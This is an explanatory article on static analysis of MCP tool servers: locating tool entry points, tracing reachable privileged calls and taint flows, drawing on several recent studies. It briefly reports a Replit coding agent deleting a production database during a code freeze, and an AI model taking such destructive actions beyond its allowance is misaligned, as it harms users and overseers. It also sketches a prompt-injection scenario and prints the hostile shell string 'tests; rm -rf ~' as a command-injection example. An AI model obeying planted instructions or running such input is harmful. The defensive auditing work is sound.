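# Static analysis of the permissions used by LLM tool servers: finding privileged API calls and classifying them by sensitivity

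## What is a tool server, and what does auditing its permissions mean?

A tool server is a program that lets a large language model do more than take in and produce text. It offers the model functions, such as reading a file, querying a database or closing an issue in a bug tracker, and runs the matching code when the model requests one. Most tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024 so that any model application could use any server without custom code for each pair. By July 2026, the protocol's main development kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains it.

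A tool server's code may delete files, start programs or change records in a cloud account, and little of this is visible from outside. Auditing its permissions means reading the source code to find out which of these things each tool can do. A privileged call is, roughly, one that uses authority over something outside the program. In *An Empirical Study of Privilege Usage in Large Language Model MCP Servers* (2026, in Chinese), Zhang, Feng and colleagues collected 1,609 open-source servers, audited 200 of them and found an average of about 41 privileged calls per audited server.

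### Host, client, server and tool

The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a code editor. It holds the conversation and passes it to the model. For each server, it also creates an internal connector, called a client, that exchanges messages only with that server. The server runs as a separate program on the user's machine or a remote one. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another, and that the host is responsible for security policy and user consent. Servers can also supply data and prompt templates, but only tools perform actions.

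The following server is invented. It helps a programmer with issues and tests.

```python
import os, subprocess, requests
from mcp.server.fastmcp import FastMCP
from settings import TRACKER      # address of the issue tracker

mcp = FastMCP("repo-helper")

def call_api(method, number, body=None):
    headers = {"Authorization": "Bearer " + os.getenv("TRACKER_TOKEN")}
    return requests.request(method, f"{TRACKER}/issues/{number}",
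                            headers=headers, json=body).json()

@mcp.tool()
def get_issue(number: int) -> dict:
    """Read one issue from the tracker."""
    return call_api("GET", number)

@mcp.tool()
def close_issue(number: int) -> dict:
    """Close one issue in the tracker."""
    return call_api("PATCH", number, {"state": "closed"})

@mcp.tool()
def run_tests(path: str) -> str:
    """Run the project's tests."""
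    return subprocess.run(["pytest", path], capture_output=True, text=True).stdout

def clear_cache(path):            # left over; no tool calls it
    os.remove(path)

mcp.run()
```

The decorator `@mcp.tool()` turns the function below it into a tool, and the text in triple quotes becomes the tool's description. Two of the tools use the helper `call_api`, which reads a secret token from the process's environment and sends a web request with it. A GET request fetches a record, and a PATCH request changes one. The `FastMCP` import follows the Python library from before the protocol's July 2026 revision.

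Suppose the user types "issue 41 is fixed, please close it". The client has already sent the server a `tools/list` request and received each tool's name, description and expected arguments, which the host has placed in the model's input. The model outputs a structured request for `close_issue` with the number 41. The host may show this request to the user for approval. The client then sends a `tools/call` message, and the server runs the function `close_issue`, which is the tool's entry point. That function calls `call_api`, which sends the PATCH request, and the tracker closes the issue. The result goes back to the model, which writes a reply or requests another tool. Older accounts of MCP, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, begin with an initialisation handshake. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July 2026 revision removed this handshake and that every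 request now carries its own version information.

These messages contain a tool's name, arguments and result, but they don't show that `close_issue` reads a token or that `run_tests` starts another program. A tool definition in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has no field for permissions. Optional "annotations" describe the tool's behaviour, but clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. Zhang and colleagues question the value of such approval, because the user sees only a rough description of the tool and can hardly judge what its code will do.

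### Whose rights the server uses

A server on the user's own machine normally has all the rights of that user because of how it starts. Local servers mostly communicate over stdio, in which the client launches the server as a subprocess and the two exchange messages over the standard input and output streams (Model Context Protocol, *stdio*, 2026). Operating systems by default run a new process under the same account as the process that started it. A server started by an editor the user opened can therefore read the user's private keys and delete the user's documents, although `get_issue` needs neither ability. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who wants a server to run with fewer rights has to build the isolation themselves.

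Credentials add to this authority. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), stdio servers should take their credentials from the environment, as the example does with `os.getenv`. What the token permits depends on how the user issued it. Almost all of a remote server's authority comes from its credentials, since its code runs on somebody else's computer and has no direct access to the user's files.

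An Android app lists the kinds of access it needs in a machine-readable file called a manifest, and the operating system blocks protected operations for which the app has no permission. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with MCP, which defines messages and roles but leaves safety to the host and the developers. This is partly because MCP is a message format and has no control over the underlying operating system. The November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) acknowledged that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

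Bühler and colleagues wrote before the specification's revision of 28 July 2026, but their contrast still holds. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login infrastructure, still described that revision as current in September. The revision drops sessions and tightens the rules for logging in to remote servers, but its list of changes includes no permission manifest or sandbox. It also deprecates Roots, the feature that lets a host tell a server which folders to work in. The specification's frequent use of the word "capabilities" can mislead newcomers, because the word refers to protocol features that a client or server supports, which grant no access to anything.

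Some controls exist around the protocol. A remote server may show a caller only the tools the caller's credentials allow. The new revision also puts the tool's name in a web header, so a gateway can refuse a request for `close_issue` without opening the message. Both controls work on whole tools and do not restrict a tool's code once it runs. For local servers, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients use a sandbox with minimal default privileges, but it requires only that a client offering one-click installation show the user the exact command and get approval before running it. AgentBound is an attempt to add the missing layer of control from outside, with a manifest for each server and an engine that enforces it.

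### What a tool's authority limits

A host cannot rely on the model to request only the right calls. The text a model reads may contain instructions that an attacker planted, an attack known as prompt injection. A stranger could file an issue telling the model to close all the others, and a model that fetched it through `get_issue` might comply. The model may also make mistakes. Bühler and colleagues cite a coding agent on the Replit platform that had access to a live production database, mishandled some empty inputs, and deleted the database during a freeze on code changes. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) holds that attack and error overlap in MCP, because a planted document and a model's own mistake about a tool's parameters can lead to the same unauthorised action.

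Whatever the cause, a misled model can do no more damage than its tools allow. It could call `close_issue` on every issue in the tracker, but it could not use that tool to delete the project, even if the token permitted it, because the tool's code sends only one kind of change. Zhang and colleagues base their study on this limit. They say earlier research concentrated on attacks and defences and paid little attention to the permissions that determine how destructive an attack can become.

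There are two limits on what a tool can do. The first is what its code will do for any arguments the model might supply. The second is everything the server process could do with the user's account and its token, which becomes the relevant limit if the code has a serious flaw or a malicious author. For `get_issue`, the first limit is much tighter than the second. For `run_tests`, the two are nearly the same because `pytest` executes the Python files it finds, so anyone who can get a file into the tested folder can run code as the user. An audit that starts from the tools and traces their calls measures the first limit.

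Access control can limit the damage from an attack, but Bühler and colleagues concede that, in their own system, it cannot stop an attack that stays within what the policy allows. For example, closing the wrong issue requires the same permission as closing the right one.

This is also why a privilege differs from a vulnerability. A privilege is authority that the code can exercise, usually because its job requires it, while a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make the code do what its author did not intend. A server with forty privileged calls may contain no vulnerability. In the example, `run_tests` has the privilege of starting a process, and it passes the command as a list so that `path` remains a single argument. If the author had pasted `path` into one string and given that to the system's command shell, a path such as `tests; rm -rf ~` would have run a second command and erased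 the user's home folder. This flaw is called command injection. A permission audit should report the privileged call, `subprocess.run`, in both versions.

Whether a server is malicious is a separate question from which privileges it uses. Bühler and colleagues reproduce a "Google Maps" server whose code builds an attacker's address from character codes and substitutes it for Google's. To do this, the server uses the privilege of sending network requests, which a legitimate map server also needs.

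### Terms from program analysis

Static analysis examines code without running it. It can cover every path through a program, including those users seldom trigger, but it has to approximate anything determined only at runtime. Dynamic analysis runs the program and records what happens, so it observes real behaviour, but only the behaviour triggered during the test.

A static analyser usually begins by turning the source code into a syntax tree, in which each definition contains its statements and each call contains its arguments. In the tree for the example, `@mcp.tool()` is a decorator attached to the definition of `get_issue`, so the analyser can distinguish it from the same text in a comment, which a plain text search would also match.

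From the tree the analyser can build a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. For the invented server it looks like this:

```
get_issue   -> call_api -> os.getenv, requests.request
close_issue -> call_api -> os.getenv, requests.request
run_tests   -> subprocess.run
clear_cache -> os.remove
```

A call is reachable if a path in the graph leads from a tool's entry point to it. No path leads from a tool to `clear_cache`, so `os.remove` is present in the code but unreachable.

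Taint analysis traces data rather than calls. The analyst names a source, where the data originates, and a sink, the operation of concern, and the analyser checks whether data can flow from the source to the sink. With the model's arguments as the source and `subprocess.run` as the sink, it would find that `path` flows directly into the call.

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the authority its task needs. Auditors can judge their findings against this principle, but they need some idea of what the program's task is.

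Precision is the share of reported findings that are right, and recall is the share of true cases the analyser found. Suppose all four outside calls in the example count as privileged. Three of them are reachable. An analyser that ignored the call graph and reported all four as reachable would have a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/3. One that failed to follow the helper `call_api` would report only `subprocess.run`, with a precision of 1/1 and a recall of 1/3. The second result is more dangerous in practice because the short list looks reassuring.

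### The four steps of an audit

Zhang and colleagues and most other auditors of tool servers work through some version of the same sequence:

1. Find the tools. The analyser locates the entry point of each one, here the three functions under `@mcp.tool()`.
2. Trace their calls. Starting from each entry point, it follows the call graph through helpers such as `call_api` until it reaches functions from outside the server's own code.
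3. Pick out the privileged calls. Most outside calls are harmless, like the `.json()` that unpacks the tracker's reply, and the auditor needs a rule or a judge to separate them from calls like `subprocess.run`.
4. Classify and count them. The auditor sorts the calls into sensitivity classes, groups that share a kind of effect and a level of possible harm, and adds them up into the server's permission footprint.

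The last step is difficult even for this small server. `requests.request` reads data when `get_issue` uses it and changes data when `close_issue` does, so an auditor cannot classify the function by its name alone. The total also depends on how the auditor counts. The server has three distinct reachable privileged calls, but five if they are counted separately for each tool, because `get_issue` and `close_issue` both reach the same two.

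## How does an analyser find the tools a server exposes?

An audit has to start at the tools' entry points because ordinary calls in the code do not show what the model can trigger. In the invented server, no line calls `close_issue`. The MCP library calls it at runtime when a request for it arrives, so an analyser that follows only ordinary calls will treat the function as dead code. An analyser that treats every function as a possible starting point will include it, but will also report the `os.remove` in `clear_cache`, which no tool can reach. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) found errors of this kind when it tested existing scanners on 100 servers. Semgrep, which searches code for patterns, flagged some dangerous calls that were unreachable, and a scanner from Cisco linked a stray piece of code to a tool the server did not expose.

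Analysers face the same problem in web applications and handle it with framework models, which describe how each framework connects outside requests to functions. In Flask, a Python web framework, the line `@app.route("/issues")` above a function makes that function handle requests to that address. An analyser with a Flask model therefore treats the function as one that outsiders can trigger. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) observes that this works well for Flask and similar frameworks, whose routes are explicit, but often misses MCP tools. The invented server defines no web route, so a Flask model finds nothing in it. A remote MCP server does have a route, but usually only one, which receives the requests for all its tools.

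### Ways of exposing a tool

The decorator `@mcp.tool()` in the invented server is the simplest case, since it sits directly on the function it exposes. In TypeScript, an author can pass the function to a method called `registerTool()`:

```typescript
server.registerTool("get_issue",
  { description: "Read one issue from the tracker",
    inputSchema: { number: z.number() } },
  async ({ number }) => callApi("GET", number));
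```

The entry point here is the third argument, an anonymous function. The tool's name and code are still in the same statement, so an analyser can link them easily.

Other authors answer the protocol's messages themselves. Hou and colleagues take their main example from a real server, fetch-mcp, which downloads web pages. In condensed form:

```typescript
server.setRequestHandler(ListToolsRequestSchema, async () => ({
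  tools: [{ name: "fetch_html",
            description: "Fetch a website and return HTML",
            inputSchema: { /* url: a string */ } }]
}));

server.setRequestHandler(CallToolRequestSchema, async (request) => {
  const args = RequestPayloadSchema.parse(request.params.arguments);
  if (request.params.name === "fetch_html") {
    return Fetcher.html(args);
  }
  throw new Error("Tool not found");
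});
```

The upper function answers `tools/list` and the lower one answers `tools/call`. The upper one contains the name `fetch_html` but no code for the tool. The lower one is a router that uses the name in the client's request to choose which tool to run. An analyser has to connect the two functions through the string `"fetch_html"`. The Python library has a similar pair of decorators, `list_tools()` and `call_tool()`.

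To see how common each style is, Hou and colleagues went through 100 Python projects and 100 JavaScript or TypeScript projects by hand.

| How the project exposes its tools | Python | JavaScript/TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Direct declaration: `@server.tool()` or `server.tool(...)` | 54 | 30 |
| Explicit registration: `add_tool(...)` or `registerTool(...)` | 1 | 14 |
| Protocol-level dispatch: the project's own handlers for `tools/list` and `tools/call` | 13 | 44 |
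| Other or mixed | 32 | 12 |

An analyser that recognised only direct declarations would cover about half of the Python projects and under a third of the others. In JavaScript and TypeScript, routers are as common as the two simpler styles together. The last row is hard to interpret because it combines projects that use custom wrappers or mixed styles with projects in which a quick pass found no known pattern. Hou and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 200 projects, so the figures are a rough guide to servers in general.

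The libraries also change, so any rule that depends on a particular import or class name needs checking against each major version. On 4 December, months after the hand count, Meob PostgreSQL Tools' *pg-cve-mcp 2.0.1 Released* (2026) announced a server with five tools built on version 2 of the Python library.

### How MCP-BiFlow joins names to functions

Hou and colleagues built MCP-BiFlow, an analyser for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript servers, on the open-source analysis framework YASA. The analyser recovers the entry points in three steps before it traces any data.

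MCP-BiFlow first looks for the code that tells clients a tool exists, and it recognises 10 ways of publishing a tool. For each match, it records the tool's name, the location in the syntax tree, a candidate for the function behind the tool, and the evidence for the match. It often has to trace a variable back to its origin, because the developer may have imported the registration function under another name or wrapped it in a helper. If the tool is described as an object, MCP-BiFlow looks for the function in fields with names such as `execute`, `handler` or `callback`. For `fetch_html`, this step finds the name in the list of tools, but the function behind it appears only in the router.

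Next comes dispatch, the code that chooses a function when a call arrives. MCP-BiFlow recognises 16 variants, which Hou and colleagues group into four families:

| Family | How the server chooses the function | Typical code |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol dispatch | A general handler receives every tool call | `setRequestHandler(CallToolRequestSchema, ...)` |
| Branch dispatch | The code compares the name with fixed values | `if`/`elif` chains, `switch`, `match` |
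| Registry dispatch | The code looks the name up in a table of functions | `map[name]`, `map.get(name)` |
| Reflective dispatch | The code builds a function's name from the tool's name | `getattr(self, f"handle_{name}")` |

One server can combine several of these patterns. For example, the router in fetch-mcp is a protocol handler with a branch inside it. For every match, MCP-BiFlow records the tool's name, the function that receives the call, and the branch that leads to that function.

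The last step joins the two sets of records by tool name to produce a triple ⟨*t*, *h*, *r*⟩ for each tool, where *t* is the tool, *h* is its handler function and *r* is the relevant branch of the router. If the two records for a tool have different functions, MCP-BiFlow uses the one from dispatch, since that is the code that runs. If it finds no dispatch code for a tool, it uses the function from the publication step and sets *r* to ⊤, meaning that no branch applies. This happens when a tool is declared with a simple decorator. In the example, the triple consists of the tool `fetch_html`, the function `Fetcher.html`, and the branch in which the name equals `"fetch_html"`.

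### Why the branch matters

Suppose the author of fetch-mcp added an invented second tool, `clear_downloads`, to the same router:

```typescript
  if (request.params.name === "clear_downloads") {
    return Files.clear();        // deletes a folder
  }
```

The router runs only one branch per call. An analyser that took the whole router as the entry point for both tools would find a path from `fetch_html` to `Files.clear` and wrongly report that a tool for reading web pages can delete files. It would also wrongly report that `clear_downloads` can send web requests. Including the branch in the triple lets the analyser attribute only the web request to `fetch_html` and only the deletion to `clear_downloads`.

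The error grows quickly with the number of tools. If a router serves *n* tools and each has *k* privileged calls, the correct total over all tools is *nk*. An analyser that ignores the branches assigns all *nk* calls to every tool, so the total becomes *n*²*k*. For 10 tools with two calls each, that is 200 instead of 20. The server still has 20 distinct privileged calls, so the mistake might not show up in an audit of whole servers, but it would make an audit useless for telling a user which tools are safe to approve. Code before the branches, such as the line that parses the arguments, runs for every tool, so an auditor should count any privileged call there for each of them.

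A table of functions can cause the opposite error. The invented server could, in outline, route its calls like this:

```python
HANDLERS = {"get_issue": get_issue,
            "close_issue": close_issue,
            "run_tests": run_tests}

@server.call_tool()
async def route(name, arguments):
    return HANDLERS[name](**arguments)
```

An analyser that can't interpret the table finds one entry point, `route`, and can't identify what `route` calls, so it may report no privileged calls. The registry rules in MCP-BiFlow address this by reading the table and matching each name to its function.

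Hou and colleagues tested how much entry-point recovery contributes to MCP-BiFlow by switching it off. The reduced version reported 287 of the 424 findings they had confirmed by review, a loss of about a third. Because all 424 came from the full version's output, the comparison doesn't measure how many tools the full version misses. They acknowledge that the full version can miss tools when a server relies on reflective dispatch, creates its handlers at runtime or uses a wrapper specific to one framework. The analyser can also miss a vulnerability after finding the correct entry point. They write that MCP-BiFlow missed the known vulnerability in fetch-mcp because it lost track of the arguments further along, although their results table marks the same case as detected.

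### Simpler rules, and a language model's suggestions

Zhang and colleagues describe a much shorter set of rules. In Python, they treat functions under the `@MCP.tool()` decorator as tools. In TypeScript, they do the same for functions passed to `registerTool()`. If a developer has used `setRequestHandler()` to replace the standard handling of tool calls, they search the router for the tools it calls. They say they studied many styles of router and located the tools in them accurately, but they don't list those styles or give an error rate for this step.

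The hand count by Hou and colleagues gives some idea of what such rules could miss. The Python rule matches the style of 54 projects in 100. It would leave out the 13 with their own protocol handlers, the one that uses `add_tool()`, and some or all of the 32 in the last row. In JavaScript and TypeScript, the two rules match 58 projects, but as Zhang and colleagues state them, they don't cover the 30 that use the plain `tool()` method. These shares do not apply directly to Zhang and colleagues' results, because their program may well cover more than their description and they studied a different set of servers, all with more than 20 stars on GitHub. Still, the count would leave out the privileged calls of any tool the rules missed, so missed tools are more likely to have made the average of about 41 per server too low than too high.

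Zha and colleagues think fixed rules are too brittle for the variety of languages and frameworks in use. Their analyser, SCAN-MCP, scans for common registration patterns and then has a language model propose which function belongs to which tool. It accepts a proposal only if three checks on the source code succeed:

1. The function is in the file that registers the tool, or in one of the project's own files that can be reached from there through imports.
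2. The surrounding code connects the function to the tool's schema, name, description or dispatch path.
3. The function's signature, or the matching branch of a router, really is at the location the model gave.

SCAN-MCP stores the model's explanation and stated confidence but does not use either in its decision. Using the model to find tools and the checks to verify them is sensible, because the model can recognise unfamiliar ways of registering tools and the checks will reject any function it invents.

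SCAN-MCP still could not resolve 9,654 of the 90,200 tools in 10,121 servers, or nearly 11%, and excluded them from further analysis. Zha and colleagues inspected all 754 tools in a sample of 100 servers by hand and found the handler or dispatch code for every one, so most of the unresolved tools probably have visible code that the analyser failed to connect to them. On the same sample, they report a recall of at least 99.6% for the steps that reconstruct a server's tools and code, which is hard to reconcile with the share of tools left unresolved across the full collection. It is safer for a permission audit to list unresolved tools as unknown, because an omitted tool looks the same in the totals as a tool with no privileges.

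### Do general-purpose analysers recognise MCP?

Many developers already run a general security analyser on their code, which could also find the tools if it recognised MCP entry points. Of three widely used analysers, only Snyk Code has this capability according to its vendor's announcements.

According to Roth (2025), Snyk Code added this support on 23 July 2025. It covers FastMCP, the official Python and TypeScript libraries, and Spring AI for Java. Roth lists libraries but not coding styles, so the announcement doesn't show how well Snyk Code separates tools that share a router. Hou and colleagues describe the support inconsistently. They say in one place that it is mainly limited to simple FastMCP declarations, and in another that it includes the official libraries. In their tests, Snyk Code still missed vulnerabilities that depended on more complicated dispatch.

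CodeQL, the engine behind GitHub's code scanning, apparently has no built-in model of MCP. GitHub's *Supported languages and frameworks*, as it stood in August 2026, includes Flask, FastAPI, Django, Express and Fastify, but no MCP library. That summer's updates concerned other features. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.1 (2026-07-15)* (2026) records better handling of Flask and of Angular, a web framework, and in September GitHub (2026) highlighted version 2.26.4's support for a new version of Go and more precise alerts for Rust. GitHub's release notes for CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026) describe a new query for system prompt injection, which looks for outside text that can get into a model's standing instructions but does not identify a server's tools.

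CodeQL is still usable despite the missing model, because users can add their own sources and sinks. Zhang and colleagues use it to build call graphs after their own rules have located the entry points. But Hou and colleagues found that CodeQL's default queries detected only one of 32 known MCP vulnerabilities, so a clean result from those queries does not show that a tool server is safe.

Semgrep does not appear to have announced support for MCP entry points either. Its `semgrep mcp` command, added in September 2025 (Semgrep, 2025), instead runs Semgrep itself as a tool server so that a model can request scans. Semgrep matches patterns wherever they occur, so it can find both `subprocess.run` and `os.remove` in the invented server without identifying which functions are tools. However, its results would not show that only `subprocess.run` is reachable.

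In October 2026, GitHub opened a public preview of AI Scan, which covers languages and frameworks that CodeQL does not, according to GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026). These could include MCP, though GitHub does not name it. AI Scan looks for vulnerabilities, so its results would not provide a list of tools and their privileges.

### The entry points of the invented server

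The invented server needs only the simplest rule. An analyser reads the line `mcp = FastMCP("repo-helper")` and notes that the variable `mcp` now holds a server. It then collects every function whose decorator calls `tool()` on that variable. A search for the literal text `@mcp.tool` would work here too, but it would fail if the author had called the variable `app`. None of the decorators sets a name, so each tool takes the name of its function. In the form that MCP-BiFlow uses, the result is:

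```
tool           handler        branch
get_issue      get_issue      ⊤
close_issue    close_issue    ⊤
run_tests      run_tests      ⊤
```

The functions `call_api` and `clear_cache` have no decorator, so neither is an entry point.

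## How does it trace the calls each tool can reach?

Once the analyser has the entry points, it can look for the calls behind each tool. Published audits do this at three depths, which support different conclusions:

| Depth | What it can establish | Result for the invented server |
|---|---|---|
| Name matching | The source contains the call | `os.getenv`, `requests.request`, `subprocess.run`, `os.remove` |
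| Reachability analysis | A tool can lead to the call | `os.getenv` and `requests.request` from both issue tools, `subprocess.run` from `run_tests` |
| Taint analysis | The model's arguments can influence the call | `number` flows into `requests.request`, `path` flows into `subprocess.run` |

Name matching is the only method that reports `os.remove`, which no tool can reach. Taint analysis also leaves out `os.getenv`, because the code always passes it the fixed string `"TRACKER_TOKEN"`.

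### Matching names

*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies name matching to 2,562 servers from the directory MCP Market. Its program removes installed packages and binaries from each project, parses the remaining files into syntax trees, and compares the calls in each tree with a database of sensitive operations, such as `open()`, `os.system()` and `socket.bind`. If a syntax error prevents parsing, the program searches the raw text with regular expressions.

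The method is fast, and the analyst can extend it to another language with a parser and a list of names. It doesn't need entry points, so unusual ways of registering tools do not affect it. But a match may be in dead code or a test script, and the regular expressions may match a comment.

Names are also ambiguous. Li and colleagues' examples include `read()` and `connect()`, which many unrelated libraries use for harmless methods. Conversely, if a developer writes `import subprocess as sp` and then calls `sp.run`, a matcher will miss the call unless it interprets the import. Li and colleagues write that they examine how calls propagate through helper functions, but the implementation they describe has no call graph. Their counts therefore describe what the projects contain, which may differ from what a model could trigger.

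### Following the call graph

Zhang and colleagues start at each tool's entry point, build the call graph recursively with CodeQL, and collect the calls to functions outside the server's own code. In outline:

```
trace(entry_point):
    to_visit = [entry_point]
    visited, external, unresolved = empty sets

    while to_visit is not empty:
        f = remove one function from to_visit
        if f is in visited: continue
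        add f to visited
        for each call c in the body of f:
            targets = the functions that c may run
            if targets is empty:
                add c to unresolved
            for each t in targets:
                if the project contains the code of t:
                    add t to to_visit
                else:
                    add (t, location of c) to external

    return external, unresolved
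```

For `close_issue`, the analyser first finds the call to `call_api`. The project contains that function, so the analyser searches it next and finds `os.getenv`, `requests.request` and `.json()`, which all belong to outside libraries. It records these three calls and stops. A later step identifies which count as privileged. Zhang and colleagues do not mention a list of unresolved calls, which an audit needs for the same reason it needs a list of unresolved tools.

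The hard part is working out which functions a call may run. The name `call_api` refers to one function, but in `runner(path)`, the variable `runner` might hold any of several. Pointer analysis estimates which functions or objects each variable can hold. Zhang and colleagues use what they call a lightweight version, which is fast enough to analyze many servers.

A plain call graph leaves out the conditions under which a call runs. Suppose `call_api` also called `clear_cache` when its `method` argument was `"DELETE"`. Neither issue tool passes that value, so neither could delete a file. The graph would still contain a path from each tool to `os.remove`, because it records only that one function contains a call to another.

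### Following the model's arguments

Reachability analysis also does not show who controls a call's arguments. A tool that runs tests might always use the same folder or any folder the model names. Taint analysis can tell these cases apart, and it is central to finding vulnerabilities. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in MCP servers and found that 43 involved outside input flowing into a sensitive operation. Of these, 27 were command injections.

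In MCP-BiFlow, Hou and colleagues mark the arguments in a tool request as tainted and apply six rules:

1. If the code assigns a tainted value to a variable, the variable becomes tainted.
2. If the code stores a tainted value in a field of an object, the field becomes tainted, and so does any variable that later reads it.
3. If the code passes a tainted value to a function, the matching parameter becomes tainted.
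4. If a function returns a tainted value, the variable that receives the result becomes tainted.
5. If the code builds a result object from a tainted value, the whole object becomes tainted.
6. If a tainted value reaches a sensitive operation, the analyser reports a candidate path.

The tool `fetch_html`, whose router calls `Fetcher.html(args)`, shows how the rules combine. The code behind that call, in condensed form, is:

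```typescript
class Fetcher {
  static async html(payload) {
    const response = await this._fetch(payload);
    const html = await response.text();
    return { content: [{ type: "text", text: html }] };
  }
  static async _fetch({ url, headers }) {
    if (is_ip_private(url)) throw new Error("private address");
    return await fetch(url, { headers });
  }
}
```

The source is `request.params.arguments`. The parser checks that `url` is a valid web address, but the model still chooses the address, so `args` remains tainted. Rule 3 carries the taint from `args` to `payload` and then into `_fetch`, where the code takes `url` out of the payload and rule 2 applies. The last line passes `url` to `fetch`, which sends the web request, and rule 6 produces a candidate path. MCP-BiFlow treats the test for private addresses as a guard on this path, but the value stays tainted after the test.

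The braces in `_fetch({ url, headers })` unpack an object directly into parameters, a step on this path that is also difficult for MCP-BiFlow to trace. Hou and colleagues attribute the miss they discuss for this server to this kind of unpacking combined with default values.

MCP-BiFlow searches from both ends. It computes the set of values that the model's arguments can influence and the set of values that can influence a sensitive operation, then keeps the paths that lie in both sets. It discards paths with an effective safeguard, such as a strict list of allowed values or a web address whose beginning is fixed. It uses a language model only for unclear cases.

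The analyser also traces each tool's result backwards to find text from outside the server. In `fetch_html`, it follows the returned `html` back to `response.text()`, the content of an external web page. This identifies a tool through which a third party's instructions could reach the model, although it does not add a privilege.

### Connecting a flow to a tool

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also uses taint analysis, but it identifies the tool after finding a dangerous flow. Its analyser makes two passes with CodeQL. The first treats the parameters of tool handlers as sources and searches for paths from them to functions that run commands, send web requests or access files. The analyser lists 274 such functions for Python and 93 for JavaScript and TypeScript. It reports a path only if no recognised safeguard blocks it.

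The alerts from the first pass give file locations but do not identify the tool's handler. The second pass identifies it using two sets of "anchor queries". The first set lists every function in the project with its file and line range, and the analyser picks the smallest function that encloses the start of the flow. Picking the smallest matters in TypeScript, where a handler is often an anonymous function inside a larger setup function. The second set repeats the taint search but also records the names of the functions at both ends of the flow. The analyser matches these records to the original alerts, allowing a difference of one line.

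VIPER-MCP outputs a chain of the form *tool → type of vulnerability @ line*. If several tools could be responsible, it outputs one chain for each. A router that handles many tools in one function could well cause this ambiguity, because the smallest enclosing function would be the router itself. MCP-BiFlow avoids the problem by recording the router's branches before it traces any data. VIPER-MCP can tolerate extra candidates because a later stage tests them on a running server, but a purely static audit would attribute privileges to the wrong tools.

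### Why taint analysis cannot replace reachability

A permission audit that relied only on taint analysis would miss some of the most serious privileges. For example, a hypothetical tool, `clear_downloads`, takes no arguments and deletes a folder by calling `Files.clear`. No tainted data reaches that call, so a taint analyser reports nothing, but the model can still delete the folder by calling the tool.

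The safeguards also mean something different in a permission audit. In `get_issue`, the model supplies only a number at the end of an address the developer has fixed, so MCP-BiFlow could reasonably discard this flow as harmless. But the tool still uses the network and the user's token, and a permission audit should report both. Likewise, Sun and colleagues do not count a tool as vulnerable if its purpose is to run arbitrary commands, although such a tool has more authority than almost any other.

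Reachability analysis therefore has to identify the privileges, and taint analysis can then show how much control the model has over each one. For the invented server, the two together would show that `run_tests` can start a process with an argument supplied by the model, and that `get_issue` can send a web request to one fixed tracker.

### What breaks a call graph

Reachability and taint analysis both depend on the call graph, and Python and TypeScript make it hard to build. Each of these lines could replace the `subprocess.run` call in `run_tests` and still start the tests, assuming suitable definitions elsewhere:

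```python
RUNNERS[kind](["pytest", path])                  # function stored as a value
getattr(subprocess, action)(["pytest", path])    # reflection
pool.submit(subprocess.run, ["pytest", path])    # callback
testkit.run_suite(path)                          # wrapper in another package
```

None of them contains a call written as `subprocess.run(...)`.

For the first line, the analyser has to determine what `RUNNERS` contains. *Call Me Maybe* (Bhuiyan, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as circular for JavaScript, and the same is true of Python. To find out which functions end up in the table, the analyser has to determine which code runs, which requires the call graph it is still building. Pointer analysis usually handles this by adding the calls it can resolve, working out which new values these make possible, and repeating until nothing changes. Each round takes time,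 so practical analysers simplify and lose some of the values.

Reflection means choosing a function by its name while the program runs. If `action` is the constant `"run"`, an analyser could in principle work out the target, but if the model supplies the value, it can only safely assume that the tool can call any function in `subprocess`. Analysers often fail on much simpler cases. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives an example from the Java analyser OPAL in which one line stores a class name in a variable and the next line uses it. OPAL handles names written directly into the call, but here it fails to connect the stored name to its use and gives no warning.

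A callback is a function that the program hands to other code to call later. The actual call to `subprocess.run` in the third line happens inside the library that provides `pool`, and the analyser usually does not have that library's code. Frameworks create similar gaps. *A Hybrid Approach for Automated Security Pattern Recovery* reports thatthe 2026 work 

had to restore missing calls separately, partly because the analyser Joern drops functions that a developer declares with `Depends(f)` for the web framework FastAPI to call. Callbacks also cause trouble for taint analysis. MCP-BiFlow missed one known vulnerability because it did not carry the taint into a function that the code applied to each item of a collection.

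With the wrapper, the analyser reaches `testkit.run_suite` and stops, because the package is outside the project. The result is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't show that the package starts a process. An auditor then has to judge the call by its name and documentation or analyse the package too. Name matching does worse here. Li and colleagues skip third-party packages, so they would find nothing unless their database happened to include `run_suite`.

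Python can also call functions without call syntax. Opening a `with` block runs an `__enter__` method, and reading `issue.title` runs a function if the developer has declared `title` as a property. An analyser that visits only call expressions, as in the outline above, misses these calls entirely, so they don't appear even in its list of unresolved calls.

### How much call graphs miss

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, checked reachability results for Python by running the programs. They used Joern to build a call graph of asciinema, a terminal session recorder. Only 11 of its 134 functions were reachable from the entry points in the graph. At least 113 of the other 123 ran when the researchers used the program, and the project's own test script alone ran 86 of them. In Sublist3r, another command-line program, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable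 functions ran.

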